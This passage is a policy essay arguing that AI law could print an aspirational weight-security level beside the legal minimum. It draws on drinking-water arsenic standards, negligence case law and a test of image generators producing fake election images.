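One objection to publishing an ideal is that it lets a government or company take credit for high standards without meeting them, which often happens. *Industry AI “Standards” May Be a Good Band-Aid* (Gupta, 2024) describes a test in which ChatGPT Plus, Midjourney and other image generators produced fake election pictures despite company policies against election misinformation. Gupta concludes that companies won't consistently follow voluntary practices unless the law requires them to.

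But in the same example, reporting the gap may have prompted a change. The Center for Countering Digital Hate published the results, with Midjourney in last place, and within days Midjourney was blocking fake images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The company might already have been planning the change, and blocking pictures of two politicians costs much less than reaching SL5. An ideal for weight security would need stronger support, such as a legal duty for regulators to reconsider the limit by a certain date. Without such support, regulators could leave the limit unchanged for years, as they did after the silica recommendation.

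Many companies will probably treat the legal minimum as the most anyone can expect of them, as critics also worry, but they would have the same reason to do so if nobody published a goal. A published goal at least helps others to ask for more. The Safe Drinking Water Act lets states set stricter limits than EPA's, and New Jersey and New Hampshire have both lowered their arsenic limits to 5 parts per billion. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in its original form, states could not set stricter rules in parts of AI law, and the federal minimum there would also be the maximum.

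Courts can raise the minimum as well. In a negligence case, obeying a statute usually doesn't prove that a company was careful enough. If a thief stole a developer's weights, people harmed by the theft could use a published list of SL4 controls to show which precautions had been available, as the barge owners did with radios in *The T.J. Hooper*. The ideal would then have some legal effect, but this also gives companies a reason to oppose publishing it.

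Two standards can also confuse people. EPA calls its goal the "maximum contaminant level goal" and its limit the "maximum contaminant level", and a customer could easily think that water with 2 parts per billion of arsenic is illegal because it exceeds the goal, even though it is within the limit. Water engineers have less trouble, because only exceeding the limit can lead to a penalty. Waldron argued about disagreement in general that people need a common rule to act on even when they disagree about what is right, and the legal limit provides one.

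An AI statute could avoid most of the confusion by printing the two levels side by side under plainer names, such as "required now" and "needed for safety". It should specify which level inspectors will check, when the legal requirement will next be reviewed, and what a developer must do if it can meet the legal requirement but not the level its model needs for safety. For weight theft, the statute might require the developer to tell the regulator before training the model, when it can still wait.
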